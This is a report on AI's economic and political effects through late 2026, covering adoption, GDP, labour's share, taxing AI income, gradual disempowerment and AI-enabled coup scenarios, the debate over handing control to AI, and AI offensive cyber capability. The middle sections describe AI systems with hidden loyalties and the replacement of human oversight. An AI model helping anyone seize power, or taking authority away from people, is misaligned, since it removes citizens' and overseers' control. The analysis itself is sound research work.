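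Between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026). Large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year had 32% of the employees. By August, about a fifth of the smallest firms and over a third of the largest used AI, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*.

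Surveys of individuals show higher AI use than surveys of firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of respondents used generative AI for work in November 2025. Some of them probably use it without their employer's knowledge, and a survey of firms counts a company with 10,000 users only once.

The trend in firms' use of AI is harder to measure than the level because the Census Bureau changed its survey question in November 2025. It had asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services, and it began asking whether they used it in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Part of the jump in a chart that joins the two series therefore comes from the new wording.

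### Building data centres

So far AI has added to measured output mainly through construction and equipment. Capital Economics forecasts that the largest technology companies will spend about $800 billion in 2026, twice as much as in 2025 (CBS News, *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*, 2026). That is about 2.6% of the $31 trillion American economy. The figure is rough because it includes some sites abroad and some spending unrelated to AI, and leaves out smaller companies. Epoch AI uses a narrower measure, which adds computer purchases above their 2015–2022 trend to data-centre construction and networking equipment.

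Much less of this spending counts as American output. The Spokesman-Review's *This economic idea transfixed Wall Street and Washington* (2026) reports that computer gear makes up roughly three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre, and that American companies manufacture much of it in Asia. Gross domestic product (GDP) measures production inside the country, so statisticians count the whole data centre as investment and then subtract the imports. Depending on how they handled the imports, some economists credited AI with 92% of American growth in 2025, while Goldman Sachs put its contribution at "basically zero".

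In a more careful estimate, Federal Reserve economists attributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI investment, after subtracting 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). That is about a third of the quarter's growth, although the contribution varies a lot from quarter to quarter.

Growth has since accelerated. The U.S. government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%, partly because of AI and software investment (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Business spending on equipment rose at a 21.8% rate (The Standard, *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher*, 2026).

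Some data centre construction has displaced other building. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that investment in other structures has fallen since the start of 2025, and that some businesses cannot find construction workers. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, were rising at an annual rate of 13.1%. But AI has also pushed up share prices, and richer households are spending some of the gains. Capital Economics thinks that if AI investment slowed, the largest drag on growth could come from these households cutting back.

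A finished data centre adds to output only if customers pay to use it, so this source of growth will fade unless AI makes people more productive.

### Using AI

*The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve staff (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), compares industries by how much of their work AI could do. Output per hour has grown faster in the most exposed industries, which include finance, information and professional services. But these industries were already ahead before generative AI, and the gap had not clearly widened by July. Soto and colleagues concluded that the United States was still in a buildout phase.

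National figures are similar. US labour productivity rose at a preliminary annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Tribune, *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*, 2026), but by only 2.1% over the whole year (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Growth in the latest year was therefore no faster than the average since late 2019. The annual figure may rise by two or three tenths of a point once it reflects the upward revision to GDP, which would put it only slightly above that average. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also says that the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026).

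Experiments find that people work faster with AI, but Soto and colleagues suggest that these gains don't fully carry over to firms. For example, a programmer who writes code 10% faster doesn't make a company 10% more productive if testing or sales is the bottleneck. Many firms that report using AI also use it only in limited ways. Some gains may go unmeasured, because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI halves the price of a contract and a law firm writes as many as before, its measured output could fall.

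These findings are consistent both with Ding's expectation that a general-purpose technology takes decades to spread and with a much faster change that has only just begun. Soto and colleagues cite evidence that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every several months, so the models reflected in the 2026 productivity figures were, on average, much weaker than those now on sale.

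### Hiring, pay and profits

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to Common Dreams' *Just in Time for Holidays, Grim Jobs Report Offers Latest Evidence*. The unemployment rate still fell to 4% because people left the labour force. These figures don't look like mass displacement of workers, and layoffs in September were little changed at 1.6 million.

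AI seems to affect exposed jobs mainly through hiring. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that firms using AI take on fewer young workers but dismiss few existing ones. This doesn't show up in layoff statistics, which don't count graduates who were never hired. Hiring fewer young workers could still do harm later, because junior programmers and analysts learn by doing the simple work that AI now does. Anna Wong of Bloomberg Economics suspects AI is also behind weak pay growth, which was only 3% in November. Her evidence is that raises have diverged between goods and services industries, but she offers this as speculation, and many other things affect the two groups differently.

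Income has shifted from labour to profits. Labour's share of American business income fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). By the third quarter it was 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. On a broader measure, workers received 49.6% of gross domestic income, while domestic corporate profits reached a record 13.2%, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic (Hindustan Times, *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*).

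AI cannot have caused most of the decline, which began in the 1970s. Economists blame earlier technology, cheap imports, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable firms. AI may now be adding to the decline by raising the profits of the companies that supply the boom, even before it replaces many workers.

*GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高* (2026), a report by the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, says that employees' pay in Taiwan fell from 43.03% of GDP in 2024 to a record low of 41.27% in 2025, as AI orders raised profits in the electronics industry. Chip factories need a lot of machinery and relatively few workers. Pay made up 32.7% of output in manufacturing and 47.3% in services, so pay's share of GDP can fall when factories expand, even if no one loses a job. A Taiwanese statistics official adds that some of the profits reach households as dividends.

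### Where the AI companies' income goes

By July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). That is about 0.3% of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad. The rise in the profit share since before the pandemic is worth about $1.3 trillion a year, so even if all $100 billion were profit, it would explain less than a tenth of the rise.

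On 19 November Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in the largest flotation on record (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The offer valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Do Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, a critical essay in Truthdig. Investors were paying for profits they expect later. The essay cites a Financial Times estimate that Anthropic would need $600 billion in annual revenue to earn a 20% return on its capital. Anthropic also has roughly $1 trillion of non-cancellable commitments due over the next decade, so it already owes a large part of its future revenue to suppliers.

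AI companies may grow in value long before their taxable profits grow. Since 2025, American law has let companies deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they install it, which reduces the taxable profits of companies building data centres. Shareholders generally pay capital gains tax only when they sell, and foreign shareholders usually pay it in their own country, if at all.

International payments for AI are also hard to measure. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, looked at the American trade category that includes foreign AI subscriptions. Exports were running at only about $22 billion a year in mid-2026 and imports at $19 billion, and both totals included other services such as system design. Other governments that rely on the export figure may underestimate how much their citizens pay American AI companies, because sales through a local subsidiary may appear elsewhere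 in the accounts. The category also doesn't measure the profits of firms that use AI.

### Which countries are in a position to gain

In *AI's Economic Winners* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Patterson argues that the countries with the best AI models will not necessarily gain the most. The best models help a country by attracting capital and talent. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024, nearly twelve times China's, although China's government also spends heavily. But Patterson gives equal weight to a country's labour market, public finances, financial markets and social readiness, and to whether displaced workers can keep spending.

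A firm that replaces half its staff saves money, but if every firm does so, they all lose customers. A government with sound finances can pay for retraining and benefits until people find other work, while an indebted one may have to raise taxes just as its tax base shrinks. Patterson adds that a country can gain leverage without a broad economic gain if it dominates something AI needs.

In *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (July 2026), Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues analysed an index that scored 193 governments from 0 to 100 on their readiness for AI in 2023. They compared it with four other sources, including an IMF index and broadband subscriptions. About 149 countries had complete data.

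The measures ranked countries in much the same order. The United States scored 84.8, Singapore 82.0, China about 70 and Syria about 18. High scorers were spread across North America, Europe and Asia, which Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues read as a sign of multipolarity. They stress, however, that chips and cloud services remain concentrated in a few countries. The index is also limited as a measure of power, since China loses points for a lack of open government.

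Readier countries also had much better digital government, but this is limited evidence because the two indexes partly measure the same things, as the paper acknowledges. In a stronger test, the researchers used data from 2019 to 2023 to check whether countries improved in the year after they became readier, and whether they changed after adopting their first national AI strategy. The effects were small and statistically uncertain.

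The test could easily have missed a real effect. It compared readiness in 2022 with scores on the United Nations digital-government index for 2023, but the UN updates that index every two years, so the researchers reused the 2022 scores. They describe readiness as latent capacity and state that direct evidence for AI's effects on international outcomes remains limited. The study maps which governments might benefit, using data from before most of the AI boom, but can't show whether any of them has gained influence.

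### An illustrative tax calculation

Wages are fairly easy to tax because the employer collects the tax and the worker usually lives nearby. Profits are harder to tax because a company can move them between countries by having one subsidiary pay another for the use of software or a brand.

The numbers in this example are invented. A country has a national income of 1,000, of which 600 is wages. Its government raises 300, half of it from a 25% tax on wages. AI then shifts a tenth of wage income, or 60, to profits, which the government taxes at 20%. Total income and all other taxes stay the same.

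| Share of the new profits that companies book abroad | Lost tax on wages | New tax on profits | Change in total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 12 | −3 (−1%) |
| Half | 15 | 6 | −9 (−3%) |
| All | 15 | 0 | −15 (−5%) |

The share of profits booked abroad affects the loss most, moving it between 1% and 5% of revenue. With half the profits abroad, the loss would be 4% at a profit tax rate of 10% and 2% at a rate of 30%. The loss also depends on which workers lose wages. AI is most useful in office jobs, and well-paid office workers often pay higher tax rates. If the lost wages had been taxed at 40%, the loss in the middle row would double to 18.

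The loss would be smaller if AI also made the economy grow. If the government collected its usual 30% of any extra income, growth of 3% would cover the loss in the middle row. But if the extra income were all profit, and companies again booked half of it abroad, the government would collect only 10% and would need growth of 9%.

Growth matters even more in extreme forecasts. Truthdig describes an Anthropic scenario in which labour's share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030 while annual growth reaches 15%. Two years of growth at that rate would bring the total wage bill almost back to its starting level, despite labour's smaller share. A country where AI displaced workers without such growth would be much worse off. This could happen if the growth took place in the country that owned the models.

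### Ways to tax the income from AI

Bill Gates proposed in 2017 taxing a robot that does the work of a $50,000-a-year employee about as much as the employee. Revenue would then no longer depend on whether a person or a machine does the job. But tax officials would have to decide which machines replace people. Spreadsheets replaced clerks, and a chatbot may replace one accountant and help another serve more clients. The tax would also discourage firms from adopting AI, and a country that adopts it slowly may lose more in output than the tax raises.

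A levy on the use of models would be simpler. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested that perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use could go to the government. A 3% levy on the $100 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July would raise $3 billion, less than 0.1% of the more than $5 trillion that the American federal government collects each year. A rate high enough to replace lost taxes on wages would push customers towards running open-weight models on their own computers, where there is no sale to tax. Governments could tax chips or electricity instead, but data centres can move to countries that don't.

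Other proposals rely on ordinary taxes on profits. Governments could raise the rate or make companies deduct the cost of equipment more slowly, which would reach firms that gain from using AI as well as those that sell it. Critics object that both changes make investment less attractive and that companies will book more profits in other countries. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% to discourage this. In January 2026, however, they agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main rules, and most of the leading AI companies are American.

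A country without its own AI companies may prefer to tax foreign companies' local AI sales, as several governments already do with digital services. These taxes apply to revenue, so a company making a loss still has to pay, and it may pass the cost on to customers. They also risk retaliation. Canada abandoned its digital services tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Taxes on consumption are harder to escape, because people mostly spend money where they live. A value-added tax raises revenue when a shareholder buys a car, even if the company booked its profit abroad. But it takes a larger share of income from poor households than from rich ones, which save more of what they earn, and it doesn't reach shareholders who live abroad. Governments could return some of the money to poorer households, but they would then have less to replace the lost taxes on wages.

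Finally, the state could own part of the companies. Since Anthropic went public, any government with a suitable fund can buy its shares, including governments that could never tax its profits. The market price already reflects the profits investors expect, so a fund would gain only if profits exceeded those expectations. A government could instead demand shares in return for permits, land or electricity, if the company needed them enough to agree. But it would then share in the profits of a company it regulates, and might be slow to impose safety rules that lowered the value of its stake.

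## The argument that states will need their people less

A government that drew most of its income from AI companies, whether through taxes or shares, would depend less on what its citizens earn. It might then have less reason to keep them educated, healthy and content. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this worry into a general argument that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and states without any AI system rebelling and without anyone planning it. The part about states runs roughly as follows:

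1. States serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens supply labour, taxes and soldiers, and governments have built schools and extended the vote partly to secure all three. Kulveit and colleagues rely here on Tilly's account of how rulers had to bargain for resources.
2. The state's own staff are a further check. Soldiers can refuse an order, and officials use judgment when they apply a law. Even a dictator needs people to run the secret police.
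3. AI could do much of the work, generate the taxable income, and replace many soldiers, police officers and officials.
4. Governments will feel pressure to let it, because a state that insists on human staff may fall behind its rivals.
5. Ignoring citizens then costs a government less. Elections may continue, but ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to word them, and the police can stop a protest before it starts.
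6. Other institutions may fail to correct this. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on it while it no longer depends on them.

Kulveit and colleagues think a state's dependence on its people may protect them more than elections do, though this protection is hard to notice because no state has ever been able to do without its people. In their milder scenario, people live comfortably but can no longer steer their governments. In the extreme one, people cannot meet their basic needs and might die out.

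In Mann's terms, this is mainly an argument about despotic power, which he said arises because groups in society cannot control the state apparatus once it exists. A government could gain such power without repealing any laws. The argument mainly concerns political power, but the change it describes begins with economic power, as labour loses value, and depends on military power and policing to make revolt hopeless.

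### Two related arguments

The "intelligence curse" is an argument about economic power that compares income from AI to income from oil. It is named after the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with valuable minerals to do worse than their neighbours. A government funded by income tax gains when it builds a school, because the pupils will later earn more and pay more tax. If its revenue comes from AI companies instead, the school is only a cost. Parents may still prefer human teachers, but nobody with money has a financial reason to pay for them.

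Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned in 2025 of a faster, deliberate change, in which a small group uses AI to stage a coup. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. The August 1991 coup in Moscow, for example, failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group could do without that cooperation. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack.

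This warning is about military power and control of the offices through which a government gives orders. It could come true even while ordinary workers still have economic value. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly lists takeover by whoever controls superintelligence as a separate danger from takeover by AI itself. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best models available to many parties. These measures would help against the third route, but not if a president already commands an automated army.

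### Do states serve people because they need them?

The end of conscription is a partial test of the first step. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States ended the draft in 1973. Neither took votes away from the young men it no longer needed as soldiers. But both governments still needed workers and taxpayers, so AI would probably have to remove several kinds of a state's dependence on its people at about the same time.

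Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet pensions are among the largest items in most rich countries' budgets. They also vote in large numbers, which seems to protect them well. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensions are part of a bargain with younger people, who work now and expect the same treatment later. No democracy has yet had an electorate made up mostly of people whose work it didn't need, so the example doesn't show whether votes alone would protect them.

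The history of schooling also complicates the first step. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to link public education to the state's need for its citizens. But her research finds that governments often expanded primary schooling after internal violence, to teach obedience and prevent another revolt. If she is right, many rulers were responding to a threat rather than to a shortage of skills. AI that made revolt hopeless would then weaken rulers' motive to provide schooling, even if workers were as productive as ever.

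The third step depends on where companies book their profits. If income moves from wages to profits booked abroad, a government loses revenue but still depends on its people. Only a few states, above all the United States and perhaps China, have AI companies that could one day pay enough tax on their profits to replace a large part of the tax on wages. Elsewhere, a government whose workers lost their jobs to foreign AI would still need whatever those workers could produce.

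AI has so far replaced people in particular military jobs, such as finding targets, but not in armies as a whole. In its war with Russia, Ukraine still relies on recruits to fly its drones, and on volunteers and small firms to improve them. AI has made some of these citizens more useful to the state.

### What oil states show

The history of oil states is the closest thing to a real test of this argument, because their governments have long had a large income that depends little on most citizens' work. In the standard theory of these "rentier states", as political scientists call them, a ruler who collects little tax has little to bargain over with citizens, and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

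The evidence that oil makes countries less democratic is mixed. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti found in 2019 that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over much longer periods, found no general tendency for oil to make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over oil income that foreign companies had previously kept. If so, the effect depends heavily on who collects the money. At present AI companies collect most of the income from AI, and governments get only what they can tax.

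Norway is the best-known country to have stayed democratic after discovering oil. When it found the oil, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905 and had an honest, capable civil service. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person. However, oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, so Norway still needs its taxpayers. Its experience shows that good institutions can survive a large windfall, but not what would happen if the windfall replaced nearly all other revenue.

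Autocracies differ widely too. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had one autocrat for decades. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, it fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that oil-rich autocrats share the money when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, better surveillance could make these rulers less generous by removing that threat.

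In some ways AI income could loosen a ruler's ties to the population more than oil does. An oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, and the prospect of running out of oil has led governments such as Saudi Arabia's to develop other industries. But unlike oil fields, profits and new data centres can move to another country. Oil states also sell to countries whose people have wages to spend. If AI replaced workers everywhere, it is unclear who the customers would be, although Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that increasingly serves AI systems. The comparison is therefore most convincing for an autocracy that owns a large AI industry, and much less convincing for an established democracy that taxes one.

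### Whether people would resist

Kulveit and colleagues say little about what people would do while they were losing influence. Jedlička's main criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) is that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers while society slides towards disaster. He argues that these scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse, such as companies turning profits into political influence, but none that would slow the process down.

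Organised resistance is one thing he thinks is missing. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

He also thinks that these scenarios neglect how people interpret events. A sound bank can fail if its customers believe it is bankrupt and withdraw their money. Similarly, if voters blame AI for layoffs that bad management caused, politicians will have to respond to that anger. Even the expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval that changes or stops AI development before superintelligence exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". He expects the results to differ between countries, partly because the European Union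 protects workers more than the United States does.

The best reply is that resistance works mainly when people have something to withhold. The Hollywood strike hurt the studios because they needed writers, but workers can't hurt an employer by striking if it has already replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues add that police with AI might predict and stop unrest. The Chinese data on facial recognition and protest give this some support, though the estimate is imprecise.

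Despite this reply, the argument still has to account for conflict, but the reply does make timing important, because people have the most leverage early on, when the danger is hardest to see. Early resistance can succeed indirectly. The Swing rioters did not keep threshing machines off farms permanently, but the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that constituencies near the riots elected more supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831, a year before the Reform Act.

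Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He does not specify when resistance would succeed, so his criticism makes a smooth decline seem less likely but does not rule out that people would still be disempowered after a period of unrest. Kulveit and colleagues propose countermeasures, including mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and faster democratic procedures, but they expect competition between countries to undermine many of them.

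### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

By late 2026, people in the AI industry were openly arguing about whether humans should voluntarily give up some of this control. In October, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace humans as the driving force in society. He said people shared this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives only his own views, Ball imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and invests better than people can. Once human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI, and so do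 their competitors. Ball wants people to reject this future.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters argue that if AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, people will die because others insist on deciding for themselves. They compare the handover to self-driving cars, which they think should replace most human driving once the cars are clearly safer. Others are resigned to it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who did not prefer rule by a benevolent AI but thought it much better than extinction.

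Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Critics fear that handing over some decisions would make it harder to keep control of the rest.

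In a statement reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Anthropic's chief executive called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better decisions than democracy, and that even if they were right, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He applied the same argument to government by AI. He was more open to letting AI perform whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, but wanted limits on AI building its own successors and perhaps a slower pace where it threatens jobs. He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

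Not everyone believed Amodei when he disavowed a handover to AI. He had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, though he had also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they make them less well. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers support for a handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and points to more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz instead criticizes most AI companies, which he thinks know that a handover is unwanted but have no better plan for superintelligence. He thinks the only workable alternative is not to build it.

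It is hard to know how common each view is. The account of opinion inside Anthropic comes from unnamed sources, and all the companies involved compete for customers and political favour. Williams also cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, but it comes from a single writer, Teslo.

Amodei's distinction between governing and performing tasks is clear for a car but much less clear for a ministry, where tasks such as assessing asylum claims, drafting a budget and deciding which protests need police are also part of governing. A government could delegate each of these to AI for good reasons and still hold every election on time. It would then have reached the fifth step of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* without anyone deciding to hand over power.

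### Early signs

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of income, AI's share of major business decisions, and AI's role in lawmaking and security forces. The table also lists signs that follow from the comparison with oil and the argument about revolt.

| Sign | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Workers receive a smaller share of income | Yes in the United States and Taiwan, but most of the American decline came before modern AI |
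| Governments live on AI profits instead of wages | No |
| Security forces need fewer people | In some jobs; Chinese police departments hired fewer people after buying AI |
| Protest becomes less effective | Some evidence from China, up to 2020 |
| AI makes major decisions in companies and ministries | AI does much of the drafting and coding, but there is little data on decisions |
| Governments cut services because they need people less | No known case |

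The second row is the furthest from coming true. In July, the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was less than 2% of what the American federal government collects each year, so the government would still have depended on its taxpayers even if it had taken all of that revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. If that share rose towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, and AI companies paid most of the increase, it would be a serious warning.

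Cuts in services would not by themselves show that a state needs its people less, because governments also cut school budgets in recessions. Stronger evidence would be a country where revenue rose, spending on schools and health fell, and the government neither lost votes at the next election nor faced protests over the cuts.

Delegation is further along, at least in AI companies. According to Anthropic's stock market filing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. People still supervise the work, and Amodei says it would not be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models without them. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants the government to require reports on how much of this kind of work companies have automated. Ministries could publish similar figures, such as how often officials change a benefit decision or draft law that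 a model has proposed. If they almost never do, either the model is very good or the officials have stopped checking. An independent review of a random sample could help tell which.

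## Cyber attack and defence in 2026

A ministry that uses software to draft its decisions must keep intruders out of that software. This became harder in 2026 because AI models that write good code are also good at finding mistakes in other people's code. Attackers and defenders both want that skill, and the companies with the strongest models tried to give it to defenders first.

### Why cyber capability spreads quickly

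Hacking tools are software, so they can be copied for free and sent to another continent in seconds. They run on ordinary computers, and anyone who needs a more powerful computer can rent one by the hour, along with access to an AI model. A missile force, by contrast, needs factories, launchers and trained crews, and even the cheap guidance modules on Ukrainian drones have to be made in a workshop and taken to the front. In Horowitz's theory, the need for money and reorganisation slows the adoption of military technologies, and few require less of either than hacking tools.

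Governments were buying spyware before AI was much help. In April the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, said that about 100 countries had acquired it, according to LB.ua's *Британська розвідка попередила що 100 країн мають шпигунські програми для кібератак* (2026), which cites Politico. People who could find new weaknesses remained scarce, but AI models now do part of their work. Large intelligence agencies still have some advantages, such as knowledge of their targets and long practice at staying hidden.

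### Mythos and the half-year lead

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos but did not release it to the public. The company said that models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, as Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports. Nearly 50 organisations received a preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Most of them make software or equipment that huge numbers of other organisations use, so when one partner fixes a flaw, all its customers get the fix by installing the update.

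In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations. BT became the first British company to announce that it was taking part, just as the White House cut off foreign access to the model. According to ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, officials acted after Amazon's chief executive raised concerns, and Anthropic then withdrew the model entirely. So a measure against foreign users apparently also deprived American defenders of the model for a time.

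That same month, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued that restricting Mythos no longer mattered much because models that anyone can download were catching up. Measurements support the claim that they were catching up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well in cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 16 October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, longer than Epoch's four-month average for general ability. The best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. A gap of that length places GLM-5.3 near the frontier of March or April, when Anthropic announced Mythos,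 though the two models may not be equally capable.

Half a year of progress can make a great difference, so "moot" was too strong. In December AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the generation that Washington held back in June, had failed every time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes, however, that the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, and that the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the result did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. If Epoch's lag holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra by about spring 2027.

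By September the companies were relying less on keeping whole models private and more on limiting what the public versions would do. Claude Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September, is the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 but refuses high-risk cyber requests or passes them to a different model, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. On the same day OpenAI said that Astra had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity and that it would at first reserve the strongest abilities for trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Days earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)).

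### The factoring records of September

RSA, an encryption system from 1977, relies on a public number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages, so researchers test the system by factoring ever larger numbers. The public record had stood at 829 bits (binary digits) since 2020. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the company's coding agent, Devin, and 16 days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics chips and ran it on idle machines.

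Weis said many organisations with large fleets of data-centre chips could now break 1,024-bit keys. By the standard running-time formula, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. A 2,048-bit key, the usual size today, takes roughly a billion times as much work as a 1,024-bit one. The records therefore threatened old equipment far more than current websites. They also suggest that one or two people with a coding agent can now do engineering that used to need a specialised team.

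### The attacks of the autumn

On 24 November the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used agent programs that security professionals had designed to test their clients' defences, and ran them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some attacks disabled services or gave intruders access to an organisation's systems.

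The NCSC found nothing novel in the attacks, which exploited ordinary neglect such as default passwords and badly configured systems. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency believes good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. But the speed, cost and persistence of attacks had changed. Organisations that were safe only because nobody had examined them have lost that protection, since a weakness that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes (UA.News, *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*).

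British figures can't show how large the rise was. In April the head of the NCSC, Richard Horne, said the agency was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, a rate of about 200 a year (The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026)). Its annual report recorded only 80 in the year to 31 August, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, but the agency may have changed its definition of "nationally significant". In any case, that year ended just before the rise began.

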